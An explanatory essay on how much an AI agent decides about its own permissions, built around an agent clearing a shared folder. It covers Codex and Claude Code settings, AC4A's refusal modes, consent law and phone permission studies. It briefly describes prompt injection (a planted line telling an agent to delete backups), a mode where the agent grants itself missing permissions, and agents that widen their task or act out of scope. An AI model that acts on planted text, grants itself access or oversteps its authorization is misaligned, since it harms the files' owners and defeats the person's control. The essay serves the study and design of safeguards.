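# How much of its own security setup an AI agent should decide without asking

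## What an agent's permissions are and who can set them

An AI *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task by calling tools to run commands, edit files or send messages on someone's behalf. It needs permission for each of these actions in the ordinary computing sense, which means some program has to let it read a folder or write to an account. Someone who gives an agent access to their mailbox may find out what it sent only afterwards, unless the agent has to ask first, whereas they could read a letter drafted with a chatbot before posting it.

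A *permission prompt* asks a person to allow or refuse an agent's action before it runs. Prompts keep the person in charge only if the person reads them. A long task can produce many prompts, and people then tend to answer them less carefully. This is called consent fatigue, or approval fatigue when the requests come from an agent. An agent that never asks avoids causing this fatigue, but it acts without anyone's consent.

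Suppose Dana belongs to a research group of six whose shared folder is almost full. She tells an agent on her computer to clear out the old files. Any colleague would know roughly what she wants, but she has not said how old a file must be, whether to include the other five people's files, or whether "clear out" means delete or move to an archive.

### From a request to an action

A language model only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model writes a structured request naming a tool and its arguments, a program runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation for the model to read before it writes the next request. The loop ends when the model writes an answer instead of a request. Dana's agent might first request a listing of the folder and then, after reading several thousand file names, request a deletion.

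A permission check runs between the request and its execution. The program can compare the request with a list, ask Dana, or refuse and return an error. The purpose of the check is to work without relying on the model's good intentions. However, whoever runs the tool controls this step. Anthropic, for instance, runs web searches on its own servers, and the search is usually over before a developer's program sees anything.

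The check also sees requests, which are a poor guide to the size of their consequences. Take this command:

`find /srv/shared -type f -mtime +730 -delete`

The command deletes every file under the shared folder that nobody has modified for two years. The checking program treats it as one request, so Dana gets at most one prompt, though the command may cover four thousand files. If the agent deleted the same files one by one, she could get four thousand prompts. The number of prompts therefore depends partly on how the agent writes its commands.

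### Reach, questions and who answers them

People speak of giving an agent "more autonomy" as though there were a single dial. There are at least three settings, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a separate configuration key for each. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a page of the product's documentation, gives these values:

| What the setting fixes | Key in Codex | Values |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent can reach | `sandbox_mode` | read only; write within the workspace; no limits |
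| Which actions pause for a question | `approval_policy` | any command outside a trusted set; any step beyond the sandbox; none |
| Who answers the question | `approvals_reviewer` | the user; a reviewer agent |

A *sandbox* is a set of limits on file and network access that the operating system enforces whatever the agent tries. An *automated reviewer* is a separate model that allows or blocks an agent's actions in the user's place. Its *miss rate* is the share of actions it allowed among those it should have blocked, and its *false-block rate* is the share of legitimate actions it blocked.

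The sandbox, the approval policy and the choice of reviewer are easy to confuse. An agent that never asks for approval can still be restricted by a read-only sandbox, which lets it look at files but not change them. OpenAI uses "full access" to mean no sandbox limits and no approval questions. Sending those questions to a reviewer agent doesn't expand what the original agent may do. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the same sandbox and approval policy, with a different party answering. The reviewer doesn't see every action, because those the sandbox already permits run without extra review. If the shared folder is inside the workspace where Dana's agent may write, the agent can go ahead with the deletion without asking anyone, whichever reviewer she has picked.

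Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, organizes permissions differently. Its main control is the *permission mode*, which sets which actions run without a prompt for a whole session. In Manual mode, the program asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions instead of the user, so changing the mode affects both how often the user is asked and who decides. Anthropic separates the permission mode, which determines whether the agent asks before an action, from the sandbox, which limits what the action can reach once it runs. The two products also differ in their *default*, the setting that applies when the user has chosen nothing. Codex sends its questions to the user, while recent versions of Claude Code start terminal sessions in auto mode.

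### Rules, and who writes them

A *permission rule* is a stored instruction always to allow, always to refuse or always to ask about a kind of action. Dana could write this short set for Claude Code, in the format that UT Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of course slides, teaches to students:

```
"permissions": {
  "allow": ["Read(//srv/shared/**)"],
  "ask":   ["Bash(rm *)"],
  "deny":  ["Read(//srv/shared/payroll/**)", "Bash(sudo *)"],
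  "defaultMode": "default"
}
```

The `allow` line lets the agent read any file in the shared folder without a prompt. The `ask` line makes the program stop and ask before the agent runs a shell command that begins with `rm`, which deletes files. The first `deny` entry blocks the agent's file tools from the payroll subfolder, and the second blocks commands that begin with `sudo`, which run with an administrator's rights. The last line applies Manual mode, under its configuration name, to whatever no rule matches.

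The `allow` line and the first `deny` entry both match a payroll file. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, however narrow or broad the rule. It therefore blocks access to payroll. Anthropic stresses that the program enforces this, not the model. If Dana had only typed "leave payroll alone" into the conversation, her words would have influenced what the agent tried to do, but no rule would have enforced them.

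Rules that match the text of a command can miss other commands that have the same effect. A rule for commands beginning with `rm` would miss the `find` command above, which deletes thousands of files. Dana would still get a prompt for it in Manual mode, because Claude Code requires approval for `find` with a delete option. The rule that closes the payroll files to the file tools wouldn't stop a Python script from opening them itself.

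A user can create a permission rule without opening a settings file. An example prompt from Anthropic asks whether the agent may run a test suite and offers four answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands of this form; yes, and switch to auto mode; no. The plain yes allows only that one action. "Don't ask again" stores a rule that also applies in future sessions on the same project. Switching to auto mode lets a model decide on later actions instead of the user. All three yes answers run the tests, so a user who wants only that can choose any of them.

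Dana's employer can also impose managed settings, which Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence* ranks above everything she sets herself, and a project can carry a file of rules shared by everyone working on it. The product's maker has made choices before any of them. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a survey of 21 proposed permission systems, calls a policy product-level if it is the same for all users and user-level if each user can have a different one. Dana's five colleagues, whose files are at stake, have no say in the agent's permissions except through the employer's settings or the project's rules.

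### How much permission is enough

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight design principles for computer security, and Levchenko was still teaching them from the original text in 2017 (*Principles*). The most relevant to an agent's permissions is *least privilege*, the principle that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", so that an accident or error does limited damage.

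Two of the other principles also apply to agents. Fail-safe defaults means that a program has no access until something grants it. A mistake in a rule that grants access tends to block the program, and somebody soon complains, whereas a mistake in a rule that excludes tends to let the program in, which may go unnoticed. Complete mediation means checking every access to every object, so Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of schemes that remember the result of an earlier check, as "don't ask again" does. Their glossary also includes a forerunner of the permission prompt, the "prescript", a rule to follow before gaining access that lets a person judge whether the access is needed.

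Official guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and international partners (2026) recommends strict privilege controls for agents and, for now, giving them only low-risk tasks.

The phrase "necessary to complete the job" is hard to apply because somebody has to know what the job requires. Somebody does know this for a program that prints the same report every month, but Dana's agent has only one sentence to work from. Her *authorization scope* is the set of actions she has agreed the agent may take for this task and the objects it may touch, and she hasn't stated most of it. An *out-of-scope action* falls outside that set, however helpful its purpose. Her account may well be able to delete everything in the folder, so an action can be technically permitted and still out of scope. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is asked to find room in a calendar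 for a meeting and makes room by deleting events.

Besides misunderstanding, the other reason to limit an agent's permissions is *prompt injection*, which is text planted in a page, file or message to make an agent follow someone else's instructions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, attributes the attack to systems that don't clearly separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. An agent that opens old files to see whether they matter could read a planted line telling it to delete the backups as well. According to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the risk can be managed but no product removes it. The guidance equates the possible damage with the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. By that measure, every unneeded permission Dana's agent holds adds to the damage a planted file could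 do.

### Four responses to a refusal

Sharma and Grossman built AC4A, an access control system for agents, on the assumption that the agent can't be trusted, whether because of malice, manipulation or error. A permission in AC4A pairs a resource with an action, such as reading the calendar for June 2026. When the agent makes a call, the system works out which permissions the call needs and refuses it unless the user has granted all of them. In one demonstration, an agent had permission to read the June calendar, and AC4A refused its attempts to read July and to add an event in June.

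Such refusals are routine because the agent often discovers what it needs only as it works. AC4A has four modes for what happens after a refusal. Suppose Dana's agent is allowed to read the shared folder but is refused when it tries to delete something.

1. **Ask.** The agent asks Dana for the missing permission and tells her, where it can, exactly which access the system denied. She sets the permission herself.
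2. **Skip.** The agent proposes a way round that avoids the forbidden resource, or asks how to proceed. It might hand Dana a list of old files and leave the deleting to her.
3. **Infer.** A language model works out the missing permission and drafts it. Nothing takes effect until Dana confirms.
4. **YOLO.** A language model drafts the permission and the system grants it at once. The agent retries, with further permissions if need be, until the action goes through.

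These modes can serve as a scale of how much an agent decides alone. Under Ask, it decides nothing about its own permissions, and under Skip, it decides only how to work without the permissions it lacks. Infer is a larger step than it looks, because although Dana still has the final say, she is reviewing a draft that a model wrote. If the draft covers the whole folder when one subfolder would do, she will catch it only by reading carefully. Under YOLO, she has nothing to confirm.

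Sharma and Grossman describe YOLO as "not secure at all" beyond its log of the permissions that the agent added, because prompt injection could manipulate the model that writes the permissions. Also, a refusal protects Dana only if it holds, and in this mode every refusal triggers an attempt to grant the missing permission. She can read in the log afterwards which permissions were added and what the agent used them for. That may be enough where she can undo the damage, but it helps little if the agent has erased the only copy of a colleague's measurements. Sharma and Grossman would limit the mode to cases where an audit afterwards is enough, and to experiments on how often an agent could have carried on without its user.

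Even a permission that Dana grants knowingly can allow more than she intended. In AC4A's usual scheme, "write" covers both changing and deleting, although an application may define deletion separately, and a permission lasts until someone removes it. A user who lets an agent move one appointment may also have let it delete another scheduled for the same day.

The scale has no step for an automated reviewer. Such a step would belong somewhere between Infer and YOLO, since the user no longer confirms each permission but a model other than the agent can still deny one.

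### Where Dana's agent could ask

Her one-sentence request breaks down into steps, each with its own permission and its own possible question.

| Step | Permission it needs | What the agent could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Settle what the task is | none | How old is old? Whose files count? |
| List the folder | read names, dates and owners | May I look through the whole folder? |
| Judge doubtful files | read contents | May I open files that belong to other people? |
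| Consult colleagues | send messages | May I write to the owners in your name? |
| Remove the files | move or delete | Is this list right? Archive or delete? |
| Deal with a refusal | wider access, perhaps an administrator's | May I have the missing permission? |

Listing files needlessly does almost no harm, but a wrong deletion may be permanent. Age is the only criterion Dana gave, and it is weak evidence that nobody needs a file, since raw data can sit untouched for years because it is finished. Anthropic's default instructions for the automated reviewer in Claude Code reflect these risks. Under them, the reviewer blocks the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session, mass deletion in cloud storage, and deletion from shared scratch directories by age or wildcard instead of by name.

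Dana will soon stop reading the agent's questions if it asks her every one in the table and repeats the last two for each file. But if it asks none, it will be guessing what six people are prepared to lose. Some of the answers could come from the agent's own reading of her request, a second model, a rule she wrote last month, her employer's settings or the product maker's default. Which of these decisions can be made without Dana, and who can make them?

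## What meaningful consent requires, and why repeated requests weaken it

When the agent asks Dana for a decision, she will usually answer by pressing a key. Whether that keypress counts as meaningful consent depends on what she knew and what other answers she could have given. Lawyers and philosophers have studied this problem for decades, mostly for medical treatment and personal data, and experimenters have measured how people respond to repeated requests.

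### The conditions in European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data, gives organizations six legal grounds for using someone's data. One is consent, which Article 4(11) defines as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" sign of the person's wishes. The European Data Protection Board, the EU body that issues guidance on the law, explains each of these four requirements in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020).

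Consent is informed if people know at least who wants the data, which data, for what purpose, and that they can withdraw consent. It is specific if it is given for a definite purpose, and "improving users' experience" is usually too vague to count. If a retailer asks a single question about sending marketing emails and sharing customers' details with sister companies, a yes is not valid because the question mixes two purposes. Consent is free only if people can refuse without suffering for it. The Board gives the example of a photo-editing app that fails this test because it won't run unless users let it track their location for advertising. Employers can seldom rely on consent, because staff may fear the consequences of refusing. Consent must also be unambiguous, and Recital 32 of the regulation, reproduced on the website Deceptive Design, rules out silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes.

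Article 7 of the GDPR, as published on gdpr-info.eu, adds a right to withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. Withdrawal does not make what the organization did beforehand unlawful.

The GDPR's conditions for consent make a usable checklist for the prompts Dana sees, although the law covers personal data and doesn't settle whether her agent may delete a spreadsheet. A prompt that prints `find /srv/shared -type f -mtime +730 -delete` specifies the exact command but doesn't show Dana whose files will be deleted or whether a backup exists. Refusal is a real option if the agent can then archive the files instead, but much less so if refusing always ends the task with the folder still full. Dana can grant "Don't ask again" with one keypress, but to withdraw it she has to find out where the program stored the rule.

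Deletion also fails the last condition entirely. Dana can withdraw her permission for future deletions, but that won't restore a file with no backup. When she can't undo an action, whether her consent is meaningful depends on how well she understood the action beforehand.

### Authorizing and going along

*The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* (Faden and Beauchamp, 1986) distinguishes two meanings of informed consent that doctors, lawyers and regulators tend to treat as one.

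In the first meaning, consent is an autonomous authorization. A patient gives it if she substantially understands the proposal, is substantially free of other people's control, and intentionally authorizes a professional to go ahead. Authorizing is more than agreeing, because a patient can agree to a doctor's plan just by submitting to it, as a child submits to a spanking from the school principal without giving permission for it. Someone who authorizes an act uses her own authority to give another person the right to do it, and takes on some of the responsibility for the result.

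Faden and Beauchamp call the second meaning effective consent, which is any consent that satisfies the institution's rules. These may require a signature, a witness or a day's wait. A person can meet one standard and fail the other. In their example, nineteen-year-old Carol decides, after long thought and good advice, to give a kidney to her twin sister, in a state where nobody under twenty-one can consent to surgery. She has authorized the operation, but her consent isn't effective. The opposite failure happens when hospital staff talk of "consenting the patient" and mean getting a signature on a form.

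A permission prompt reliably produces effective consent, meaning consent that satisfies the program's rule. When Dana presses a key to approve a deletion, the program gets the yes it requires and logs it. Whether she authorized the deletion depends on what she understood, which the log doesn't record. This matters when something goes wrong, because a person who authorized an action shares responsibility for it, and the log is the same whether or not she did.

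Faden and Beauchamp also deny that consent always requires disclosure. A physician who undergoes a procedure may already know enough to consent without an explanation. An experienced administrator can read the `find` command and see the danger in its last word, while Dana may see only a line of code. So when both approve the same prompt, the administrator may be authorizing the command while Dana is merely acquiescing.

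### The price of being informed

*Murky Consent* (Solove, 2024) cites a 2008 estimate by McDonald and Cranor that people would need about 201 hours a year to read the privacy policies of the websites they use. The average policy was 2,514 words long. At 250 words a minute, each policy would take ten minutes, which works out to roughly 1,200 policies a year, or a little over three a day. Policies have grown since then, and those of the twenty most-used apps in 2018 averaged 3,964 words.

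The 201 hours are an estimate of how long full reading would take, and hardly anyone reads notices in full. Shorter notices have done little good in tests. A study led by McDonald compared several formats, including a short standardized one, and found that participants couldn't reliably understand a company's practices from any of them. Omri Ben-Shahar's team simplified a notice to varying degrees and found essentially no effect on comprehension. Solove concludes that a notice can hardly be both complete and readable, because the facts themselves are complicated.

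An agent's prompts are already short and quick to read. The slow part is checking what they refer to. Dana can read "delete 4,000 files?" in two seconds, but she would need an afternoon to find out what the files are.

Cookie banners are closer to permission prompts, because they are brief and frequent and interrupt what the user is doing. *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz and colleagues, 2019) reports that more than 60 percent of popular European websites displayed them after the GDPR took effect, and that users soon tired of them. The researchers showed different banners to 82,890 visitors of a German shopping site over four months. In the first of three experiments, which varied the banner's position for 14,135 visitors, people were most likely to interact with a banner at the lower left of the screen. In the second, visitors who could only accept or decline agreed to tracking more often than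 visitors who had to allow each category or company separately, and highlighting or preselecting an answer shifted choices considerably.

Other experiments found that layout influences the answer. Machuletz and Böhme (2019), in *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems*, gave 150 university students consent dialogs with one or several purposes. Students who saw a highlighted select-all button agreed to more purposes, remembered their choice less accurately and often regretted it when reminded. Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, collected 680 consent pop-ups from leading British websites and found that 11.8 percent of the pop-ups met minimal requirements based on European law. In their experiment with 40 participants, removing the refusal button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points.

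If moving a button changes a person's answer, the answer is poor evidence of what they want. But a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that nobody was thinking, because some people don't mind accepting. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) randomized cookie banners and found that users accept all cookies more than half the time even without any manipulation. Approval rates for agents call for the same caution, since a user who approves nearly everything may be careless or may have an agent that nearly always proposes something sensible. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to slip in a request that the user ought to refuse.

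### What repetition does

Even a well-designed request reaches someone who has answered thousands of others. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept*, tested twelve versions of a consent dialog, varying three features, on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. They used response time and visits to the help page as signs of whether people were thinking or reacting. Polite wording and buttons that stressed a free choice lowered the rate of consent, although social psychology suggested that a polite request would win more agreement. People accepted the dialog more blindly the more it looked like a software license agreement.

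Böhme and Köpsell's explanation is that license agreements have taught people to click through anything resembling them. This fits the results well, but it remains an inference because the experiment varied the dialogs and not the users' past experience. If they are right, people can dismiss a prompt the first time they see it because it resembles something they have learned to click through.

In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Bonnie Anderson, Anthony Vance and colleagues repeatedly showed people security warnings while a scanner tracked blood flow in their brains as a measure of neural activity. Activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling with further viewings. This weakening of a response to something seen repeatedly is called *habituation*. Activity fell less when the warning changed its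 appearance each time.

A brain needs less work to recognize a familiar picture, so reduced visual activity alone does not show careless behavior. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018) therefore followed people for longer and outside the laboratory. Over a five-day working week, scans and eye tracking showed that attention to warnings declined but partly recovered from one day to the next. In a separate three-week experiment, people installing apps on their own phones saw warnings about risky permissions. They heeded the warnings less as the weeks passed, but the decline was much slower among those whose warnings kept changing in appearance.

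The overnight recovery suggests that spacing out an agent's questions would help, but that is hard to do when the agent may ask fifty in an hour. Varying how the questions look would help too, but it addresses only one cause of inattention. If Dana has approved fifty harmless requests, she can reasonably expect the next one to be harmless, whatever color its border is. She will stop checking because checking has never turned up a problem, and only a better selection of questions can change that.

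### Attention as a shared resource

Selecting which questions to ask is difficult partly because the party that asks doesn't bear all the consequences. Böhme and Grossklags made this argument in *The Security Cost of Cheap User Interaction* (2011), borrowing from the economics of pollution. Each unnecessary dialog uses up attention that another dialog may need. The company that shows it may gain legal cover or avoid a design decision, while the harm falls on the user and on whoever next has something important to ask. Economists call this a negative externality, and the usual result is overuse. Böhme and Grossklags therefore discuss measures such as a tax on the consumption of attention.

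Suppose Dana has the patience to examine ten prompts carefully in an afternoon, picks them at random, and approves the rest unread. One prompt conceals a disastrous deletion. If the agent sends a hundred prompts, she has a one in ten chance of examining that one. With twenty prompts, her chance is one in two. With ten, she is certain to examine it, provided it wasn't among the ninety that were removed.

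Real attention is less rigid than this. People can look harder when a request seems serious, and ten minutes' rest restores some patience. But the arithmetic shows that adding a question about a harmless action, even as a precaution, lowers the chance that Dana reads the question about the harmful one.

On the web, thousands of organizations ask the same person for consent, and none can make the others stop. The European Data Protection Board recognizes the resulting "click fatigue" in its guidelines but leaves each organization to find a way of dealing with it. An agent's maker can address the problem more easily, because one program issues all the prompts in a session and could limit their number. But the maker may not want to, since a prompt is almost no burden to it and leaves a record that the user said yes.

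### Repairing consent, or relying on it less

Solove (2013), in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, argued that laws rely too heavily on individual consent. Too many organizations collect data for anyone to manage each relationship separately. Much of the harm comes from combining pieces of data over time, so a person can weigh every request sensibly and still end up worse off. The dilemma is that if the law decides for people instead, it takes away even more of their freedom to choose.

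In *Murky Consent*, Solove goes further and calls most privacy consent a fiction. He argues that making requests more rigorous doesn't solve the problem, because people then get more requests and think less about each. It can also make matters worse, since an organization that holds an explicit yes feels entitled to do more with the data. Solove would keep consent, but he thinks a doubtful yes should grant only a weak and limited license. Whatever the person clicked, the organization should owe four duties: to obtain consent appropriately, to respect reasonable expectations, to be loyal, and to avoid unreasonable risk.

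Elvy (2024), in *Privacy Law's Consent Conundrum*, thinks more of consent can be saved. Elvy draws on a method American courts already have for examining online contracts closely, taken from *Berkson v. Gogo*, a 2015 case about terms of use that barred customers from suing. The court asked whether the customer realized she was agreeing to more than a purchase, whether she could easily find the terms, whether the button's design played down their importance, and whether the company pointed out the terms that took away rights she would normally have. Under this test, a customer may have consented to some terms and not to others. Elvy also objects to Solove's plan to demand stricter consent only where the risk is high, because it is unclear where high risk begins.

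Susser (2019), in *Notice After Notice-and-Consent*, argues that we should keep notices even if we drop consent procedures, because telling people what happens to their data gives them some power over it even if clicking "agree" means nothing. Farronato and colleagues compare consent banners on every website with a single choice in the browser, which would at least reduce the number of requests.

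Elvy's test would catch a company that hides a harsh term behind a cheerful button. But the test applies to one agreement at a time, and a person who gets a thousand requests a year can't consider them all, even if each is fair and well designed. Solove has the better argument about the number of requests, and Elvy agrees that consent alone can't protect consumers. A single browser setting would reduce the number of requests, but Solove also doubts that anyone can automate decisions that depend so much on context.

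Solove makes this argument only about privacy. Applied to agents, it would mean that a hurried yes late in a long session authorizes less than it literally says. The agent might treat it as permission to archive old files but not to delete them, and its maker would have to prevent unreasonable damage even when the log shows many approvals. Susser's point also applies to agents, since a clear list of what the agent did is worth having even if nobody approved each item.

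### Consenting to actions nobody has chosen yet

All this assumes that there is something definite to consent to. But when Dana gives her agent a task, neither she nor the agent knows which actions will follow. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) calls privacy consent "fundamentally at odds with agency", an idea it credits to a talk by Udbhav Tiwari and Meredith Whittaker. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. If a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work, the agent needs only to open that page and write in one box. Least privilege rules out any other access, even though more would often help the agent do the job better. Nobody could have listed those permissions before the user typed the request.

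This shows that permissions fixed at installation don't suit agents, but people may still be able to consent to actions they haven't seen. Faden and Beauchamp allow for authorizing someone broadly, under general guidelines, as well as narrowly, for one procedure. In an unusual case, a patient could even give informed consent to an arrangement in which a physician makes every treatment decision. Similarly, under European law, one consent may cover many operations if they serve the same specific purpose. To consent to this kind of arrangement, Dana has to understand what the agent is trying to achieve, what it can access, and how badly things could go.

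She can give consent at three levels of detail.

| What Dana consents to | Example | What she needs to understand | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A task | "Clear out the old files" | The aim and the agent's reach | She and the agent differ on what serves the aim |
| A kind of action | Moving any file in the folder to the archive | Every case the description covers | It covers a case she never thought of |
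| A single action | Deleting these forty files, listed by name | This action and its effects | The questions multiply and she stops reading |

People who consent to a kind of action, rather than to each action, can more easily overlook an exception they would want to make. Solove discusses an American law on video rentals that illustrates this. It used to require a customer's consent each time a company disclosed a title that the customer had watched. Netflix lobbied for a change, and since 2013 one consent can cover everything a person watches for two years. A customer who gives that consent may not think of the one film she would rather keep private, as she would if asked about it directly. The legal scholar William McGeveran therefore defends some friction in such requests. When Dana presses "don't ask again", she likewise gets fewer requests but may allow an action she would have refused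 if asked.

Consent to a task also ends when the task changes. If the user who asked for a comment on issue 745 then asks for a summary of it, the agent no longer needs permission to write and should lose it. Changes that start with the agent are harder to judge. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that is summarizing an issue, finds that it depends on another issue, and decides to summarize both. Most users would be pleased, but the agent changed its task because of something it read, which is also how prompt injection works. The user hadn't approved including the second issue or the rule for deciding when to look further.

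The conflict with privacy is greatest when an agent reads files. The European Data Protection Board says consent must come before data is used, but the agent may have to open a file to find out whether it is relevant. It can't ask Dana a well-informed question about a colleague's medical letter, for example, until it has read the letter. If the agent asks about each file, it must do so either before it can tell Dana enough for informed consent or after it has read the file, when consent is too late. Dana can therefore only choose which folders the agent may read.

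Some permissions are not Dana's to give at any level. On Faden and Beauchamp's account, a person who authorizes an act passes on a right or power of her own. If Dana has no right to destroy a colleague's measurements, her approval can't give the agent that right, however carefully she read the prompt, and the agent would have to ask the colleague.

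## What phone permission studies found

Smartphones have posed a simpler version of Dana's problem for more than a decade. An app needs permission to read someone's location or contacts. The operating system checks for that permission, and somebody has to grant it. Google's Android at first showed people a list of an app's permissions before they installed it. Later versions show a request when the app first needs each permission. Researchers have also tried predicting the phone owner's answers, so that she is asked only when the prediction is uncertain.

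### A list before installation

Under Android's original design, a developer declared in advance which permissions an app would use, out of 134 in Android 2.2. The list appeared on the last page before installation, and the user could accept all of it or cancel. Android's designers asked at that point because they feared that people who saw too many prompts would start accepting everything.

In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues tested whether Android's permission list informed users. They surveyed 308 Android users online and met 25 others in a coffee shop, where they asked each person to install a coupon app and said nothing about security. Of the 24 who had installed apps unaided before, four looked at the permissions, ten didn't look but knew the list existed, and ten had never noticed it. In the online survey, 17.5 percent said they had looked at permissions the last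 time they installed an app, close to the 17 percent observed in the coffee shop. Three of the ten who knew about the list said they used to read it but had stopped. This looks like habituation, since about 90 percent of apps showed a permission warning.

People who read the permission list often misunderstood it. Of 302 people who each answered three multiple-choice questions online about what a permission allows, eight got all three right. Many of the others were partly right, but the headings misled them. The permission to place phone calls appeared under "Services that cost you money", and almost as many people thought it let an app charge their credit card as thought it let the app make calls.

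The interviewers also asked people whether an app on their own phone could send text messages without their knowledge. Nine of the 25 answered correctly, which is no better than guessing. One man who got it wrong had some experience writing Android apps, but he didn't know whether texting needed a separate permission. To work out what an app can't do, a user has to know all the available permissions and notice which ones are missing from the app's list.

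The permission list did limit what each app could do, and a minority of people used it. Five of the 25 interviewees could describe an app they had turned down because of its permissions, although two of those five scored very poorly when asked to explain what permissions meant. Felt and colleagues hoped that a few knowledgeable users might protect the rest by writing reviews. But the list came too early to help most people, because someone who has never opened an app can't tell which of its features needs their location. Users also couldn't refuse one permission and keep the app, and the researchers advised against giving them that choice until people understood permissions better.

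### A question at first use

Since version 6.0, Android has let users refuse a permission and still keep the app. It asks the first time an app wants a sensitive permission, as iPhones already did. The user is in the middle of doing something at that point, so she can often tell what the permission is for. Her answer then applies whenever the same app uses that permission again.

Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) measured those later uses in *Android Permissions Remystified*. They modified Android to log every time an app used a protected resource, and 36 people carried the modified phones for a week. The apps made 27 million requests, more than 100,000 per person per day. In 75 percent of cases the person had no sign that the app was running, usually because the screen was off. One participant was playing Solitaire while the music app Spotify scanned for nearby Wi-Fi networks, which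 can reveal where a phone is. Apps used even the twelve permissions that researchers considered most in need of a prompt 213 times an hour, so nobody could have answered a prompt each time.

At the end of the week, the participants looked at screenshots of what they had been doing when an app used one of the twelve permissions. They would have blocked 35 percent of 423 requests, including 29 percent of those made when the app was visible and 43 percent of those made when it was not. For about half of the requests they wanted to block, they thought the app didn't need the data for what it did.

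When people judged the same app and permission more than once, their first answer matched their later ones only 51.3 percent of the time. The match rate rose to 83.5 percent when the researchers compared only cases in which the app was equally visible.

To explain this, Wijesekera and colleagues turned to *contextual integrity*, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. On this theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting, which depends on the circumstances, who receives the information and what kind of information it is. A weather app that reads someone's location while she checks the forecast follows those norms. If the same app reads her location at three in the morning for an advertiser, it probably doesn't. Her permission for the first use doesn't settle whether the second is acceptable, because she gave it with the forecast in mind.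 In the phone studies, researchers measured norms indirectly, by asking people whether they expected the access. Expectation is only a rough substitute for norms, since people can come to expect an app to overreach and still object to it.

Two later studies recorded what people do when a real prompt appears on their own phone. Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues, in *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (2017), followed 157 Americans for six weeks and asked for their reasons right after they decided. Participants refused 16 percent of requests, and about half of the participants refused at least once. In 68 percent of the grants they explained, they wanted a feature that needed the permission. In only 10 percent did they say they wanted the screen to go away. Three reasons for refusing each came up about 40 percent of the time: the app shouldn't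 need the permission, the app would work without it, and they could always grant it later. These reasons are sensible, which suggests that asking at the moment of use helps people reason about the decision.

Immediately after granting a permission, people said they minded in 10 percent of cases. At the end of the study, the researchers asked about permissions that apps on their phones already held, but named the data, such as the pictures on the device instead of "storage". People were "not at all comfortable" in 29 percent of cases. The two figures cover different decisions, some made before the study began, so they don't show that regret grew. More likely, people had allowed access to "storage" without thinking of their photos.

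*A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement with Android* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021) repeated the exercise with 1,719 people in ten countries and regions. Participants refused 16.7 percent of about 36,000 requests, almost the same share as before. They refused 12.2 percent of the requests they had expected and 26.9 percent of those they hadn't. Expectations also changed with use. In some cases, the researchers asked people whether they expected a request both at installation and when the prompt appeared. In a quarter of those cases, people had not expected the request at installation but were no longer surprised by it when it came.

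People refused 7.1 percent of permission requests when the app explained why it wanted the permission, and 15.4 percent when it didn't. The difference remained after Cao and colleagues controlled for country, permission type and other factors, but they didn't assign explanations at random, and they measured only whether an explanation was present. They cite earlier work that found many such explanations state the wrong purpose. A false explanation may well reassure people as much as a true one.

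After 24 percent of grants, people said they would have preferred to give the permission temporarily. Android 10 introduced an option to allow location only while the app was in use, and two thirds of those who granted location on that version chose it. Asking at first use had given people no way to allow that use without also allowing all later ones.

People refused a sixth of real prompts, whereas the participants in 2015 wanted to block a third of requests. This is partly because Android doesn't let an app show a prompt from the background, so people never see the requests they object to most. People may also lose a feature if they refuse a real prompt, whereas telling a researcher they would have refused has no consequences.

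### Predicting the answer

If people's answers depend on circumstances and nobody can ask them every time, a program might learn to predict what they would say. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017), in *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, collected data for such predictions from 131 people over about a month. Roughly once a day, a prompt on their phone appeared for them to say whether they would have allowed something an app had just done. They gave 4,224 answers, 60 percent of them refusals.

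The researchers used the answers to train a classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort new cases, here into "allow" and "deny". They tried three kinds of input:

- the circumstances of the request, namely which permission it involved, the time of day and whether the app was visible;
- the person's record of refusals for the same app, permission and visibility, and for the same permission with the same app on the screen;
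- her habits, such as how she locked her phone, how often she made calls and how many secure websites she visited.

Given only the circumstances and an identifier for each user, the classifier matched people's answers about 84 percent of the time. Adding habits made almost no difference, while adding the record of refusals raised the figure to 92 percent. The classifier also outputs a confidence level, and the phone would ask the owner only when confidence was low.

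A new owner has no record yet, so the researchers started with a classifier trained on the other 130 people and added her answers to up to twelve ordinary first-use questions. The table compares the result with simpler policies. Percentages are medians, and "questions" means prompts while the phone is in use.

| Policy | Defaulters | Contextuals | Everyone | Questions per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
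| Allow everything approved at installation | 6% | 44% | 25% | 0 |
| Ask once for each app and permission | 93% | 64% | 85% | 12 |
| Ask again when the app's visibility changes | 93% | 64% | 83% | 16 |
| Predict, after learning from first-use questions | nearly 100% | about 80% | 97% | 12 |

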